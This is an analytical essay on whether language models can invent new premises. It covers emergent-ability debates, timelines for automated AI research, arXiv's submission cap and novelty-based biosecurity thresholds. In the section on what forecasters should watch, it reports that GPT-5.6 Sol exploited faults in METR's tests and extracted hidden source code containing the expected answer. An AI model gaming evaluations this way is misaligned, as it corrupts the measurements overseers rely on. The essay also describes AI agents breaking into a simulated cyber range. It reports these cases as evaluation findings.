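| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above. If one generation of models cuts errors by that much, models can go from almost always failing the task to usually succeeding. Fixing mistakes has the same effect. A model that gets 90% of its steps right but fixes nine in ten of its errors effectively gets 99% right, and succeeds at the task 61% of the time.

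Now suppose that 49 of the steps are routine and the last needs a premise the model can never supply. The success rate is then zero, however reliable the model is on the other 49. The model in the top row also fails almost always, but it may be a generation away from success, which this model will never reach. Final scores alone would hardly distinguish the two, but scores on the separate steps would.

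Researchers have argued about abilities that appear suddenly in larger models since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters.

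In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created the effect. An arithmetic test that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for four correct digits out of five. With partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

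The reply explains the suddenness well, and Wei and colleagues had already mentioned scoring as a possible cause. But sudden abilities still matter, because partial success isn't always enough. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, and a burglar has to get through every lock. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody has found it and started recording it before the ability appears.

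### The hardest cyber range

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a sudden gain on the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an AI agent tries to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

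*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to challenge models for much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. These are good reasons not to expect the same success rate against a real company. They would explain the difference between the models only if GPT-5.6 Sol had faced harder conditions, but AISI had switched off Sol's safeguards too.

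A steady improvement could produce a result like this. If the attack took 50 steps, a model with 93% reliability per step would succeed in fewer than 3% of runs and would probably fail a dozen in a row. A model with 99.9% reliability would succeed eleven times in a row more often than not. Nobody has published the real number of steps or the reliability of each, but tests on smaller tasks show more gradual gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

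The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This counts as generating on the four-task scale, because a hypothesis about a weak point in a network uses familiar ideas such as accounts, permissions and software bugs. A forecaster who had used Zahavy's limit to rule out such an attack would have been wrong, even if Zahavy is right about physics.

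### Forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues present its November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. It published the panel's spring answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

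| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
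| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his view"), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

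The estimate is uncertain. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the scores rose between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public report leaves out the evidence for this.

Even if the figure of 1.7 is right, it is weak evidence about whether models can reach new premises. By the formula at the start of this section, AI could speed up research by that much even if people still did steps that used to take 58% of the research time. Most of the tests in METR's index also have clear goals and checkable results, so a rise in the index could come entirely from better work within existing ideas.

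The forecasters rely on what they call research taste to get from today's speed-up to a machine that can replace the best researchers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A researcher with good taste who can run only one of ten possible experiments tends to pick the most informative one. In the model, taste improves as AI systems get more computing power and better algorithms. The forecasters estimated how fast it improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. In November, a simple extrapolation of taste gave July or September 2027 for the first milestone in the table. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, and in the median case AI had already matched the taste of a median researcher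 by September 2026.

The forecast could depend on jumps between the median researcher and the best, where the forecasters include no separate barrier. If the best researchers are just better than average ones at choosing among familiar kinds of experiment, extending the trend is reasonable. But if they stand out because they sometimes question a premise that everyone else accepts, rapid progress up to the median would be little evidence about progress beyond it.

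The definition of the milestone makes the forecast less sensitive to such a barrier. Suppose a company could have either thousands of fast AI researchers who only improve on current methods, or a small team of brilliant people who might find a new method in ten years. A company planning for the next year or two could sensibly choose the AI. That choice would meet Lifland and colleagues' definition, even though the AI researchers could not form a new premise. The 2025 version sets a higher bar, because the AI must match the top human researcher's taste and make all human researchers obsolete.

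A limit would matter more after that point. The forecasters ask how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take if only taste improved. If the first takes 12 months and each takes 70% as long as the one before, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and all later doublings happen within 40 months of the start. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, as in the median case of the December 2025 model, the first three take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, and later ones take even longer. In 38% of that model's simulations, the doublings got faster. A limit that slowed the growth of taste, or made good ideas harder to find, could turn explosive growth into gradual growth.

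Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, discussed missing paradigms in the same 2025 post. He found it plausible that current AI can't keep learning on the job as people do and that it needs far more examples than they do. But he wasn't sure that either problem had to be solved to automate AI research, and he expected new paradigms to follow soon after AI had sped research up. That expectation assumes that automated researchers can find new paradigms, or that people will find them with AI speeding up their work. If Zahavy is right, only people could come up with the central idea of a new paradigm.

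The group's record gives some reason for caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Their dates have also moved in both directions. Their December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Others also moved their dates earlier after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

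### Checkable tasks, open-ended tasks and later dates

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended evaluation, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected.

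This is valuable, direct evidence about research, but a paper can fail for many reasons, such as a dull question, a careless experiment or an unsupported conclusion. Better taste or more reliable work could fix all of these without a new premise. Some open-ended tasks, such as writing a fair review of a field, don't need a jump, and some very surprising ideas are easy to check, as the Jacobian counterexample was. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe would therefore delay automated research whether or not Zahavy's limit exists. Their expectations about society depend even less on jumps, because they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology.

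The later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel can also be explained without a limit on jumps. Under the panel's definition, AI has to outperform strong professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even a theoretical physicist probably spends far less than a tenth of the working week inventing principles, so a system that never invented any could still qualify. The panel's dates presumably reflect doubts about cost, reliability and whether AI can meet the standard in every occupation.

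The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Combined with the median of 2050, this implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so the overall chance would not reach 50% until later.

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that, by the end of the year, the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In mathematics, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge proved one of these problems, the Riemann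 hypothesis, with Claude's help in November 2026.

### Could the missing paradigm arrive soon?

People who think language models have a fundamental limit often conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post, disputes the inference. It relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *a* years will probably last about as long again. In one common version, the chance that the next comparable advance arrives within *t* years is

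$$\frac{t}{a+t}.$$

The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 *a* is 9. The chance of another advance as large is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so *a* is about 16, and the chance of an advance on that scale reaches 25% in just over five years.

The post also answers two objections. The first is that good ideas may get harder to find, but the number of researchers keeps growing, which in practice has roughly cancelled this out. The second is that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but much of that time went into building bigger systems, and companies now have the computers. If current methods stopped improving, these companies would quickly try the alternatives they already know about.

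However, the rule gives a very wide range. On the post's list of landmarks, the next entry after the multi-layer network of 1967 is deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985, but the wait was 34 years. The rule gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this doesn't refute it. The result also depends on who draws up the list. Adding backpropagation, the training method that became popular in 1986, would split the long gap in two.

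A more serious objection is that the next big advance may not supply the missing ability. If only half of such advances would do so, the chance of the right one within three years falls to about 12%. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued that a model that learned by imitation can't become one that keeps learning, or counted Ord's hyperpolation among the problems that larger models won't solve. Another calculated that an agent learning 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten. Such an agent would be almost useless, so most of the progress towards a good one could bring no visible benefit.

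The post predicts that AI itself will speed up the search for a new paradigm. That part of the argument is weak if AI cannot form new premises, because it could test people's ideas faster but could not supply the crucial one. The basic argument still holds, since people found every earlier paradigm without such help. A limit on language models would therefore be a reason to widen a forecast towards later dates, but not to dismiss the early ones.

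### Fast search or new premises

AI research has an advantage over physics because many of its ideas can be scored within hours or days. A researcher can train two small models with the same computing power and see which makes fewer errors. AlphaEvolve's method of proposing changes and keeping the best ones suits this work well.

Several landmarks in AI seem like things such a search could have found. The transformer kept an existing mechanism called attention, which lets a network relate any word in a text to any other, and dropped the older practice of processing words in order. It soon beat earlier systems on standard translation tests. Having models write out a chain of thought raised their scores on existing mathematics tests.

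Other landmarks fit less well. Through much of the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks often scored worse than rival methods, and a search that kept only the best-scoring method would have abandoned them. Training chatbots on human ratings replaced the goal of predicting text with that of giving answers people like. This makes a model slightly worse at predicting text, so somebody had to decide that prediction was the wrong measure. These steps resemble Einstein's willingness to pursue a theory before the evidence favoured it.

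AI research could probably advance a long way through fast search, with people occasionally changing the goal. How far depends on $s$, the share of the work that only people can do, which nobody has measured. If $s$ is 2%, research could become at most 50 times faster, and if $s$ is 30%, at most about 3.3 times faster. A 3.3-fold speed-up would still bring many advances forward, but it would make the most extreme forecasts for 2027 very unlikely.

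### What a forecaster should watch

Partial scores on long tasks give the earliest warning of a sudden ability, because they rise while the final score is still zero. The length of tasks models can complete is a less reliable guide to automated research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that no one knows what length, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the growth of the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and two doublings would raise it to 2, or three times the original speed.

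Cheating can spoil any of these measures. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured task length depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

None of these measures would detect a new premise. To look for one, a forecaster could ask laboratories how many of the research directions they adopted came from a model, and how those turned out compared with directions people proposed. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluation regularly with better models. If reviewers who didn't know who wrote the resulting papers began to accept them, and other researchers then built on the ideas in them, that would be much stronger evidence than another rise in test scores.

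How past claims about what AI cannot do have turned out is also evidence. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that the previous ten years had "basically been one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Ord's remark about the absence of new mathematical results stayed true for about two years. If ten such claims had all failed, and nothing else distinguished the next one, it would have an 11-in-12 chance of failing too under Laplace's rule of succession.

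But that record is biased, because a claim that AI will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed, so every settled case is a failure, however many other claims still stand. The claims that fall early are also likely to be the easiest to refute, and "can't multiply four-digit numbers" has little in common with "can't form a new premise". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that predictions of a technology arriving by a certain year have a poor record too. A fairer count would start from a list of both kinds of claim, written down in advance with a test and a deadline for each.

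## What a limit would mean for using these systems

A laboratory that agreed with Zahavy would let its scientists choose the questions and premises, and use language models to work out the consequences and test them. The gluon result came about roughly this way. Physicists doubted the textbook argument, and GPT-5.2 then guessed and proved the formula. A laboratory that disagreed with him would also ask its models which premises to question. Nobody knows who is right, but asking takes so little effort that it is a sensible choice anyway.

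Suppose a scientist needs 15 minutes to read and judge a model's proposal, and a good proposal would save 500 hours of work. Asking saves time on average if more than one proposal in 2,000 is good, so even someone who thinks Zahavy is probably right should ask. An experiment to test the proposal might take 100 hours, which would save time on average only if the proposal had more than a one-in-five chance of being good. Believing in the limit should therefore affect which proposals scientists test more than whether they ask for proposals.

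A company that uses a model to diagnose faults in its machines mostly needs familiar causes, so a limit on inventing new ones would rarely matter to it. But when no known cause explains a fault, the model may keep proposing familiar ones, much as astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. The company can have the model report when no known cause fits well and send those cases to an engineer. This is worth doing whether or not the limit exists, because current models often miss conflicts that nobody has pointed out.

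Leaving all the premises to people could waste abilities that models already have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before their release these models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. People had already posed the two problems, so the solutions don't show that a model can choose a good question. Claude's proposal of a long chain of theta lifts in the work on the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence. If Alpöge had asked Claude only to derive consequences from his own ideas, he might never have seen that proposal.

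### A pause before relying on an answer

*The Socratic PAUSE*, a proposal from November 2026, calls for human judgement at every step of research, rather than leaving AI to make the discoveries and people to justify them afterwards. The steps are jump, deduction and test, from Einstein's cycle, plus induction, and AI systems now contribute to all four, although not equally well. Human judgement is still needed after a computer has checked a proof, for example, because somebody has to decide whether the formal statement captures the intended problem.

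The main concern is that AI speeds up producing ideas far more than checking them, so people can become more confident than the evidence justifies. A researcher suggests a mechanism, the model elaborates on it, and the researcher puts the elaboration into the next prompt as if it were established. After a long conversation, it may be impossible to tell which parts came from a published paper, which from the researcher and which from the model. The proposal uses the term "verification debt" for the checks still outstanding when people build on such a result.

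Researchers would pause at four points: when they choose a hypothesis from a brainstorm, put a method to the test, turn a result into a claim, or carry that claim into a paper. At each one they would go through five steps, whose initials spell PAUSE:

1. **Pin down the claim.** What exactly does the researcher have to decide?
2. **Ask and challenge.** What would a knowledgeable reviewer object to, and which observation would weaken the conclusion?
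3. **Uncover assumptions and alternatives.** What must be true for the claim to hold, and would another explanation fit the facts equally well?
4. **Scrutinise the evidence.** Does the cited source really support the claim? Does the code pass tests based on the research design?
5. **Exercise judgement.** The researcher accepts the claim for a stated use, revises it, rejects it or defers it, and records why.

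In the proposal's worked example, a model designs a robot controller that, in simulation, follows a path more accurately than the old one. Before trying it on a real robot, the team finds that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with real measurements or tuned the old controller with the same care. They check the noise and rerun the simulation. They don't claim the new controller is ready until they have compared it fairly with the old one and tested it on hardware.

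Nobody has shown that the PAUSE protocol works, and the evidence for it is indirect. Classroom studies suggest that pausing after a question can lead to more considered answers, and other research has found that people rely less on bad AI advice if they have to think before accepting it. The proposal outlines a study that would plant errors in research tasks and compare PAUSE with unrestricted use, an ordinary checklist and a delay of the same length. The delay is an important control because researchers might catch more errors just by taking longer.

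Listing assumptions, the protocol's third step, doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the false one. Einstein and Grossmann might have gone through all five steps in 1913 and still missed their mistake about static fields. The fifth step suits the equivalence principle well, because in 1907 a researcher could have accepted the principle for exploration without accepting it as established, which is close to what Einstein did.

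The case for such a check doesn't depend on Zahavy's limit. If models could propose sound new axioms, researchers would have more ideas to check, and some would be harder to judge.

### When ideas cost almost nothing

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are good, and a laboratory has time to test 20. Testing 20 at random would find 0.2 good ones on average. A quick screen that keeps 80% of the good hypotheses and 10% of the bad ones would leave 8 good and 99 bad, so testing 20 of those at random would find about 1.5 good ones on average.

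Generating 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality wouldn't help, because the laboratory could still test only 20, and the same proportion of those that passed the screen would be good. A better screen would help a great deal. If it kept only 1% of the bad hypotheses in the original example, about 18 hypotheses would remain, and the laboratory could test them all and find all 8 good ones. The exchange rate between discoveries and hallucinations determines how many bad ideas come with each good one, but when ideas are easy to generate, the number of discoveries depends mostly on selection and testing.

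arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has run into this problem. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions it received in three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

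On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions. It calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv has also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles.

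Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. The average increase over the previous two years was about 2.8% a month, so the cap had no obvious effect on the total. One month is weak evidence, though, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen faster without the cap. The total is also an incomplete measure of success, because shorter delays would better show whether the cap gives moderators more time for good papers.

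The rule is also easy to work around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has matched the amount of science it accepts to its moderators' time rather than to how much science people are doing. Avasthi argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let a researcher get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions. The objection has some force, because a limit on the number of papers treats a productive scientist and a spammer alike. Under arXiv's rule, the last two of Einstein's four papers from November 1915 would have had to wait until December, unless he had been allowed to post them as revisions.

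But arXiv's moderators have limited time, and without a cap, careful authors wait behind everyone else's thin papers. Screening quickly for quality would be better than a cap, but it could reject papers with new premises, which may look odd and use unfamiliar arguments. Similar signs led gravitational-wave physicists to ignore the paper Collins sent them. Moderators could reduce that risk by reading a random sample of the rejected papers more carefully.

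### Novelty as a line in safety rules

Some safety frameworks set separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with novel ones. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel ones.

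In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold. One reason was "weak novel ideation". The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design, however the testers worded their prompts. Anthropic also found that the model had poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below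 CB-2 but doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden change in advance. He also wants to know which scores would have met the CB-2 threshold.

The results support Anthropic's judgement, but the claim that a model cannot invent would be a weak safety argument even if it were true. A model can help with known weapons without inventing anything. CB-2 doesn't require a jump in Zahavy's sense either, since a specialist can design something new by combining established methods. That counts as generating on the four-task scale, and the GPT-6 Astra models already generated in that sense when they broke into the simulated company network.

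People can also supply the idea that a model lacks. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked five teams of biologists and language-model experts to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams that included plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and a team without a specialist scored highest for innovation. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The sample is tiny, but the exercise suggests that a model with few ideas of its own can still make people with general training much more capable. The exercise was defensive, but a malicious team could divide the work in the same way.

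Tests can also miss rare events. Suppose a model produces a dangerous new idea in 1% of attempts. A test of 20 independent attempts would find none 82% of the time, but someone who made 100 attempts would get at least one 63% of the time. That person would still have to recognise the idea, which may take expertise they lack. If the next model's rate were 10%, the old model's test result would offer little reassurance. Abilities have risen that quickly on other long tasks.

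Regulators would do better to set thresholds by what teams can achieve with a model than by whether the model's ideas are new. They could measure how much time the model saves, how often plans succeed and how much expertise users need. When the result is close, caution makes sense, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability could do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Anthropic judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called that judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities. It did the same with Mythos 5.1. These restrictions also burden legitimate biologists, who have to apply for access to the less restricted version.

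### Checking a claim that AI cannot do something

Anyone relying on such a claim should check which of the four tasks it concerns, which models were tested and when, and what budget and tools they had. The table applies these questions to three claims.

| | Language models can't invent axioms | Models can't learn unfamiliar games | Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Inventing | Mostly generating | Mostly generating, plus judgement and reliable execution |
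| Models and date | None tested; Zahavy's argument dates from January 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
| Budget and tools | None, since there was no test | No simulation program like Tycho's | Web search and research tools; 16 hours in the team exercise |

People often apply a claim about one task to another. Zahavy's argument gives a company no reason to avoid using a model to diagnose faults, and no reason to assume that a model can't help an attacker.

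The answer to the second question shows whether a claim rests on a measurement or only on an argument. An argument can still be right, but a company that depends on it should run its own test. A measurement applies only to the models tested, so the company should repeat the test when it changes models.

The same model can do better when it has more room to write or can use tools. In the Kan-extension experiment, four models gave twice as many correct answers when they had 50% more room to write. Tycho succeeded on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using tools, so a company that read the low spring scores in August should have tried a system with tools before deciding that AI couldn't do the work.
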